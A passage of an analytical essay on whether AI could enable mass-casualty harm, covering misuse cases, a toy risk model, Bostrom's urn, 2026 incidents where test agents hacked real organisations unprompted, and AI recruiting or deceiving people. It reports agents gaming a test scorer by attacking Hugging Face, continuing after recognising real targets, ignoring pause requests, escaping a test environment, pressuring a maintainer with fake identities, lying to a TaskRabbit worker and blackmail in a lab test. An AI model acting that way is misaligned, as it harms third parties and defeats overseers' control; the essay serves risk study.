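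Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the more dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they coordinate the AI's work, rather than in technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware. The figures cover only people whom Anthropic caught and don't show what they could have done without AI. CyberScoop nevertheless summarises the September report as finding that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

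Even if that is right about hacking, it may not apply to weapons that kill on a large scale. An agent trying to steal data can fail at a hundred companies and still succeed at the next one, and each failure takes almost no time or money. Failure in a laboratory takes days, uses up materials and may injure the person doing the work.

Fraud is mostly limited by labour, and AI can supply much of that labour. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that claimed all their members were human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, or about 94 per person. The studio also hired real people for live video calls and other checks the AI could not pass. Without AI, it would have needed a far larger staff to deceive as many victims.

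Other fraudsters have changed their methods less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to make its existing work quicker and more accurate "rather than building new workflows around AI". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers typically combined AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) also describes AI as an addition to long-standing tactics. These findings are compatible with a large increase in harm, because fraudsters can reach many more people with familiar methods.

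### Bombers who asked a chatbot

Two American attacks in 2025 involved a chatbot and a bomb. On 1 January, a US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the explosives he had packed into it went off. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

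In May a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. They also accused another man of supplying him with materials.

AI appears in the record of both cases, but there is no public evidence that it changed the outcome. The soldier had military training, and the Palm Springs bomber, if the accusation was correct, had human help. People now use chatbots so widely that police will find conversations with them after many crimes, much as they have long found internet searches. Two cases are too few to establish whether chatbots matter. Researchers would have to compare how often would-be bombers build a working device with a chatbot's help and without it.

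### Rockets and laboratories

The cases in the September 2026 report that come closest to mass killing involve organised weapons programmes. Anthropic describes three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The cell in northern Yemen used Claude to develop software for a guided rocket and carried out a live field test. Anthropic says that the people who used Claude to develop weapons already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. The AI probably saved them time on work they would have attempted anyway.

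Intent is much harder to judge in the five biological cases. In May 2026 a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter a mosquito-borne virus at a military research institute so that it would spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Such research might lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the scientists might not know which their superiors wanted.

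In another case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting a bird flu virus to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's better models blocked the most dangerous material, so the exchanges took place on weaker models, which Anthropic judges gave limited and mainly clerical help. The company says these cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

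Unlike the beginners in the laboratory trials, these researchers already know how to do the work. An Associated Press story published by WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models far too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

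| Case | What AI did | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Most of the tactical hacking | Probably the speed and number of attempts; unclear for the break-ins |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Nearly all the work in at least one theft | Probably, by letting a few people rob many organisations |
| Dating apps | Ran thousands of false personas | Yes, in the number of victims |
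| Las Vegas and Palm Springs | Answered questions | No public evidence that it did |
| The Yemen rocket cell | Helped write guidance software | Perhaps saved time |
| The five biological cases | From clerical help to drafting research plans | No known harm |

Apart from the two bombings, almost everything known about these cases comes from AI companies, which choose what to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, so they may not resemble typical misuse. Developers also cannot see how people use models that run on the users' own computers. But an attack that killed millions would be almost impossible to hide, and no publicly known attack carried out with AI's help has come anywhere near that scale.

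### A small model with invented numbers

The number of catastrophic attacks to expect in a year depends on three things multiplied together:

Expected attacks = people with intent × share of them with ability × chance of success

Suppose that 500 people in the world want to kill millions, that 0.2% of them (one person) could make a serious attempt in a given year, and that such an attempt has a 5% chance of success. All these numbers are invented. They give 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. The table shows what happens if an AI tool raises the number of people who could make an attempt from one to ten.

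| Invented scenario | People with intent | Share with ability | Chance of success | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 500 | 0.2% | 5% | One in 20 years |
| The tool raises ability tenfold | 500 | 2% | 5% | One in 2 years |
| The same, but newcomers are less competent | 500 | 2% | 5% for the first person, 1% for the other nine | One in about 7 years |
| The tool raises ability tenfold and better defences halve success | 500 | 2% | 2.5% | One in 4 years |

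In the second row, the same 500 people want the same thing, and 490 of them still can't make a serious attempt, but the risk is ten times as high. If attacks happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a decade rises from about 39% to more than 99%. The fact that very few people want to commit mass murder doesn't answer this concern, because the 39% figure already takes it into account.

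The third row is probably more realistic than the second, because people who need a tool to take part will usually be worse at the rest of the job than those who could manage without it. The result also depends heavily on the size of the gain. With the 1.42-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task, the modeled rate would rise only from one attack in 20 years to one in 14.

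The model also treats the three numbers as independent, which they may not be. Ability here means ability among people who want mass death, and if Aum is typical, they are less capable than their education would suggest. An AI tool that explained things as many times as needed might help such people more than most, or they might ignore its advice, as Aum's leaders might have ignored a sensible colleague. Intent could also rise if people who had never considered an attack because it was out of reach began to consider one. And a person may try more than once, as Aum did after many failures, so even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, the chance that one eventually does is higher.

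The first number counts only people. If a misaligned AI caused a catastrophe that no human wanted, it would still add to the total, so the model can show that misuse is a serious danger but not that it is the only one.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the most extreme case in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people don't know how to un-invent a technology.

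Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. They need materials that are very hard to get, but scientists could not have been sure of that before doing the physics. If anyone could have made nuclear bombs at home from ordinary materials, a few people would have used them on cities, and governments would have struggled to stop them. In his view, people avoided this by luck, because physics happened to make the bombs hard to build.

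In what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has limited power to solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which is over a billion people.

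In the invented model, easy destruction would give all 500 people the ability to attack. They would then carry out about 25 attacks a year, even if the chance of success stayed at 5%. The argument is hard to dismiss because it assumes very little malice. But it also assumes that some future technology will be that easy to use, and no evidence from past inventions could settle whether one exists. In one of the misuse scenarios Martin describes, AI spreads cheap, powerful weapons until the world is "permanently vulnerable".

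CFR's *Lessons Learned* similarly concludes from the Tokyo attack that technology increasingly lets people outside government inflict mass destruction. The attack is weak evidence for this, because a rich and determined organisation spent years on the project and killed about as many people as a single gunman sometimes does. Critics of Bostrom's argument can argue that motive, organisation and detection stopped Aum from doing worse, and that these would still limit an attacker with better tools.

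Motive is the weakest of these limits, since the hypothesis already allows for few people having it. Organisation looks like a stronger limit, because a mass attack takes months of discipline and the people who want one often can't keep a group together or judge evidence calmly. AI could weaken this limit by doing work that would otherwise need colleagues. Anthropic reports that individuals and small groups now run hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This kind of help is less useful to an attacker who still has to make and deliver something physical.

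Detection has worked better after attacks than before them. The police had not stopped Aum before the subway attack, even though, as CNAS notes, it had already used its weapons. The investigation of the 2001 letters took more than eight years, with 25 to 30 full-time investigators and over 10,000 interviews. AI could make detection harder, because a plotter who needs fewer accomplices has fewer people who might inform on him. But anyone who plans an attack with a commercial chatbot leaves a record with a company that is looking for such plans. The company can ban him, though he may soon return. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that had sent it the virus request, the operator was back within days.

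Bostrom's remedies are far stronger preventive policing, which in the extreme case would mean watching nearly everyone, and far stronger global governance. Martin warns that even surveillance needed against dangerous individuals could spread to other purposes and end up supporting totalitarian rule. AI has already made such surveillance cheaper to build. According to Anthropic, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service, and had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes dossiers on people.

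## Can an AI do serious damage through computer networks without being told to?

When states and criminals used AI agents for hacking, as the Chinese group GTG-1002 did in 2025, people picked the targets. In 2026 agents also broke into organisations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AISI disclosed such incidents within two weeks of one another. These incidents are the best test so far of the intent claim, which is that an AI-enabled catastrophe requires someone who intends the harm.

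### Seven hundred agents and a test score

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent attacking its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

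OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to break into practice software and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company meant the agents to work separately and offline, and gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have so that it could measure what they could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of what followed.

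OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, according to Hugging Face's published reconstruction, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

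The agents apparently wanted only a passing score. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, because the practice software couldn't be broken into in the way the task required. They soon worked out the hidden data anyway, but they had read that the scorer would also check how they found it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the data.

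Some of the agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was not allowed. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

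Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, since a model may write one thing and act on another. There was also far too much of it for the three investigators to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could redact what the investigators published, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the redactions they note. But the agents' actions fit the stated motive well. Of the 898 tasks in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An agent that wanted to hurt Hugging Face would have had no reason to care which task it had.

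### Real companies in a pretend exercise

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The instructions in each test told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm it worked with, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online.

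The incidents involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and it carried on. It got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
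- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't show how often a model would attack a real company if it could, because it depends on how many of the runs had an open route to the internet.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* is more critical, and describes the same pattern as at OpenAI, where a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had identified a problem. The misconfiguration explains how the models got online and why they were confused at first, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system. In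 two of the four runs, however, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

AISI's case is harder to blame on a faulty connection, because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

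In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable, which may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

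### What people chose

Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI is known to have wanted any of this. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An AI can do real harm that no person meant, so the intent claim is false for harms of this size.

| Where it happened | What people chose | What nobody asked for | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
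| OpenAI's test | Very hard hacking tasks with weaker safeguards | Leaving the test environment and attacking Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and some private data |
| Anthropic's tests | Open-ended hacking tasks, without checking that the machines were offline | Breaking into three real organisations | Stolen credentials and access to company data |
| AISI's test | A hacking task with open internet access and misuse filters off | 19 actions against real people and organisations | None found |

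People had told all of these models to hack something, but they wanted the models to attack the test targets and not other systems, so these cases still count against the intent claim. Some reported cases did not involve a hacking test. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research. California alleges that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got out of its test environment and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours.

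The upstream claim holds in every case, as it nearly always does, but people varied a lot in how knowingly they gave the agents access. AISI connected agents to the internet deliberately, Anthropic did so without realising, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. OpenAI's case is therefore the clearest counterexample to the critics' premise that an AI can't reach dangerous systems unless somebody decides to give it access. The premise would still hold if any indirect route to the outside world counted as giving access, but it would then be nearly trivial.

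The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that a competent safety reviewer would have flagged some earlier decision. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. A reviewer who saw those warnings would surely have objected to restarting the tests. It is less clear that a reviewer would have objected to AISI's decision, because open internet access was common in such tests and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. A reviewer might easily have approved the same setup a year earlier, and AISI says it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

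On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismisses talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" and calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI had described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed", and it says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Both sides have a stake in how the attack is described, but their descriptions are compatible, because OpenAI could have directed none of the agents' actions and still have been careless enough to make them likely.

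The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the public record covers about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about. METR is also investigating the hacking incidents, separately from its November study of Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR doesn't seem to have published further results by early December.

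### When code damages machines

The agents in these cases took passwords and data, but nobody has reported that they caused a death or broke a machine. To kill people on a large scale through a network, an AI would have to affect something physical, such as a power grid, a water plant or a chemical works.

Software has done serious damage before, without help from modern AI. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. In December 2015, hackers whom Ukraine linked to Russia cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies.

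Stuxnet and the Ukrainian attack show that machinery can be damaged without a person at the machine. But people planned both attacks, spent months or years preparing them, and wanted the damage. The 2026 incidents involved hacking that nobody ordered, but it caused no physical damage. No publicly known case combines unordered hacking with physical destruction, so the claim that an AI could cause such destruction without being told to is still an inference.

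The strength of that inference depends partly on what agents can already do. AISI tests them on simulated networks, where they have to carry out an attack with many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) finds that performance rose with the amount of computing AISI allowed and was still rising at the largest amount it tried. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so success on them doesn't show that an agent could attack a well-defended system.

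Real systems aren't always well defended either. Anthropic's models got into all three organisations with basic techniques, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. Hugging Face did notice, and it contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. The defences of infrastructure companies probably vary as widely. An attacker who breaks into a company's office computers still has to reach the equipment that runs the plant and understand it well enough to cause something worse than an ordinary shutdown.

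### What stops a break-in from killing people

If an AI agent opened the chemical plant's valve over the network, as in the earlier example, other protections could still prevent a disaster. A well-designed plant has a separate safety system, which can close a second valve or stop the process when it detects a dangerous condition. Some protections have no software at all, such as a disc that bursts at a set pressure. Staff may be able to close a valve by hand, and emergency services can evacuate people living downwind. The agent would have to defeat several of these protections, and it can't reach all of them over the network.

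Hackers can break into safety systems. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as they should, but future attackers may avoid the mistakes that triggered the shutdown.

In Ukraine, workers limited the damage by driving to the substations and switching the power back on by hand, and customers had electricity again within about six hours. Longer blackouts are far more dangerous. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some of them for days, and the state health department counted 246 deaths. At that rate, it would take about 4,000 such storms to kill a million people. But a much longer blackout would be deadlier, because water treatment, fuel deliveries and food supplies would also start to fail. So an attacker trying to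 cause mass death through the grid would mainly have to stop people from repairing it.

Large numbers of agents could matter here because repair crews can deal with a few damaged substations, but not with hundreds at once. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year. The attack on Hugging Face shows that hundreds of agents can divide up work and keep at it for days. OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had been using to communicate, which wiped their messages, but by 8 July agents had set up a new message board. However, OpenAI also describes agents that ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work. Plants also differ in equipment and layout, so a method that works at one may fail at another.

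An agent trying to get a better test score has no reason to cause a blackout, though it might cause one by accident. On 4 July the agents generated so much activity that they knocked out an internal OpenAI service, though none of them is known to have wanted to damage it. Mythos 5's malicious software hit a security company that the model didn't know existed. If agents behaved like this on the network of a hospital or a water company, people could die. But such accidents usually stay local, and staff can make repairs without anyone opposing them. A catastrophe would probably require either agents with a goal that depended on keeping the systems down or a failure that spread faster than people could contain it.

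Ordinary faults already give operators some practice in dealing with outages. In November 2026, a run of outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be to blame, but said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) lists the explanations that emerged as a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

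Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That would be the most expensive cyberattack ever, but the damage would still be less than 1% of the world's annual output. Whether it crippled a society would depend less on the total than on which systems went down and for how long. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

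Few independent assessments have examined how close current models are to doing serious damage through computer networks without being told to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but it examined the danger from AI speeding up AI research, not from agents attacking infrastructure.

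The physical protections also need to be maintained. Ukraine's crews could restore the power by hand because the substations still had manual controls and the companies still had people who knew how to use them. A more modern grid may have fewer of both. A company that removes its manual controls and lets its repair staff go might save money for years, but it would be unable to restore power by hand if a person or an AI locked it out of its own network.

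## Could an AI get people to do the physical work for it?

An AI that could not do enough damage through a network would need people to act for it in the physical world. It could hire them, deceive them, convert them to its cause or coerce them. This is the obvious reply to critics who are reassured by the hands claim, which is that every AI-enabled catastrophe would require people to act for the AI in this way.

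Holden Karnofsky develops this reply in Cold Takes by comparing AIs to hostile people on another planet who have only the internet to work with. The comparison depends on how many of them there are, not on their being cleverer than people on Earth. He estimates that a company that had just trained an AI able to do anything a person can do from a computer could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Some copies could earn money while others looked for human allies, using lies, blackmail or a sincere promise that the AIs would probably end up in charge and would treat their helpers better. The allies could then rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only human tenants.

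Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to defeat humanity and cooperate with one another, to ask whether they would succeed. Even on that assumption, their large numbers would help with some tasks more than others. Hundreds of millions of AIs could each hold a conversation at once, but only a few people have a key to any particular pathogen store.

Richards and colleagues would counter manipulation the way organisations counter phishing, with AI literacy and protective software. They think guessing at a superintelligence's tactics produces no concrete measures. Their approach works best against deception. A chemical plant that makes technicians confirm unusual orders with a colleague they know has some protection against lies from an AI or a person. The approach works much less well when an AI hires people. Banks and police learn about new scams because victims lose money and complain, but someone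 paid $25 for an odd errand has lost nothing and has little reason to complain.

### Errands for strangers

The closest thing to a real test of Karnofsky's comparison is the sabotage campaign that Western officials accuse Russia of running in Europe. Sahuquillo (2026) writes in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* that the Kremlin lost many of its agents there through expulsions and has outsourced operations to people such as students recruited over the messaging app Telegram. Vladimir Putin dismisses the accusation.

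*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, and handlers often started recruits on simple tasks for very small sums before moving them on to arson or explosives. Eleven of the recruits were under 18, and the younger ones often didn't know who the real client was.

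In one British case, the recruit never found out who had hired him. Over three nights in May 2025, Roman Lavrynovych attacked a car and two properties linked to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on orders from a Telegram user called El Money. According to Global News' *2 men sentenced to prison for arson*, nobody has revealed who El Money is, and the promised payment never came. The judge called Lavrynovych a "useful idiot" and sentenced him to seven years in prison. A misaligned AI with a Telegram account could have sent much the same messages without Lavrynovych being able to tell that they came from an AI.

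But the campaign depended more on personal contact than this case suggests. Some recruits heard from people they had known before the war, others came through friends or prison contacts, and a group of Serbs trained for its missions in person. An AI would start with none of these ties. Handlers also seem to have needed a different kind of person for the harder jobs. ICCT identifies 26 people who clearly supported the Kremlin. All but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence, and they often earned several thousand euros, arguably because they were willing to carry out more sophisticated attacks.

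Many recruits were bad at the work. Two men who travelled from Spain to burn military equipment in Lithuania failed to set it alight. Three Ukrainians did blow up a railway line in eastern Poland in November 2025, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section, but one of them reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence. Recruits may be more competent than these cases suggest, because investigators learn most about the people they catch. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and they rarely identify the perpetrators.

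AI agents can already request small physical tasks from people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post paid tasks through a software interface. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal analysis of such arrangements, quotes a request for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 and hand it to "my human David".

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine came through channels meant for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Some tasks looked like fraud, impersonation or scouting of locations. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 tasks with one false alarm, but the site had no such defences.

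It is unclear how many of these tasks an AI thought up. People can also post through the software channels, and Mehta and Deshkumar found only suggestive evidence of agents acting alone. The site labeled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from the software channels, so the labels didn't help workers tell the difference. The study also doesn't show that workers completed many of the tasks. Only 37 had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no filled places. The study does show that some people are willing to do the work, since at least half of the tasks attracted 29 or more applications.

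### A prank at an airport

The best-known killing by people who may not have known what they were doing is that of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. In February 2017, two women wiped a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur's international airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both women said they believed they were filming a prank, and that the men who hired them had paid them for harmless pranks on strangers before. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia on the day of the attack.

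No court established whether the women were telling the truth. The trial judge found enough evidence to order them to present a defence, but in 2019 prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against one of them and accepted a guilty plea to a lesser charge from the other. If their account is true, an unwitting helper can carry out even the lethal step.

However, the killing took a lot of preparation by people who knew the plan. They met the women in person, rehearsed them and supplied the poison, and an AI could not do any of this just by sending messages. The women's own task took a few seconds, required no skill and killed one man. An AI planning something far larger would have to find a dangerous step that looked equally harmless, or find people to do all the work that did not look harmless.

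The best-known case of an AI deceiving a worker comes from a 2023 test by the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. GPT-4 asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange was more staged than many retellings suggest, because a researcher operated the browser for the model and the testers had prompted it to reason out loud. The test showed that a model could invent a plausible excuse when it needed one, but not that it could plan and run a deception by itself.

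Models have since deceived people far more often, including on the Chinese dating apps that Anthropic exposed, but in that case a business run by people was using Claude to do it.

### Fourteen minutes of conversation

An AI that could change people's minds would not have to hide its purpose from them. The strongest test so far of how well AI persuades is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026, since revised). It compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group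 chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best and were paid for about eight hours of research. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further still. Many of the debaters then practised against the same AI, but it stayed 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters.

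The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, and those claims don't have to be true. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to. This casts doubt on the hope Richards and colleagues place in AI literacy, although the experiments didn't test whether training would help people notice false claims.

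In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some had talked to an AI, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These are large effects for such short conversations, but they are a long way from recruiting someone for a plot. The donors gave a well-known charity pennies they had only just received. Nobody asked them to break the law, handle something lethal or help a stranger whose purpose they couldn't check. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any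 effect on donations. An accomplice would have to stay convinced until the job was done. An AI could talk to them every day, but nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations make the effect last or grow.

Average effects may also be the wrong measure, because an AI that needs only a few accomplices could look for unusually suggestible people. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man, told his chatbot companion that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. "That's very wise," it replied. Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook reports that the judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime. But the idea was Chail's own, so the case shows that a chatbot can strengthen an intention, which is easier than creating one. Someone in his condition would also be a poor choice for careful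 work that takes months.

### Threats

There is very little evidence about coercion, and no publicly known case of an AI threatening someone into doing physical work. Fornusek (2026), in *German court convicts Ukrainian man in alleged Russian sabotage plot*, writes that Moscow recruits Ukrainians with money or coercion, but doesn't say how often it uses either. Krook cites a laboratory test by Anthropic in which an AI threatened to reveal the affair of a fictional employee at a fictional company. Krook also describes a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer responded by telling the story on his blog. The software maintainer whom an agent pressured during AISI's hacking test also refused.

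Threatening people is riskier than deceiving them, because someone who is threatened knows that something is wrong and may go to the police. But threats may work on people who can't be bribed, including some of the few with access to dangerous materials, and an AI that could read their email might well find something to threaten them with.

### Who decided?

Criminal law has long dealt with people who use others as tools. Krook explains that an innocent agent is someone who unknowingly commits a crime for another person. The law treats the person who used the innocent agent as the perpetrator. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who ate it and died. Saunders was guilty of murder, even though his wife had carried out the fatal act.

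The law can usually find that the person who arranged the errand had decided to cause harm, as it did with Saunders. If an AI arranged the errand on its own initiative, there may be no person who made that decision.

Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money, then discovers that it has hired people to run an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime. A court can't convict the AI, and the workers are guilty only if they knew enough. Krook proposes to close part of this gap in criminal liability by making users and workers strictly liable, regardless of intent, when they take risks that are common knowledge. That might make people supervise their agents more carefully, but a conviction under such a law wouldn't show that anybody intended the harm.

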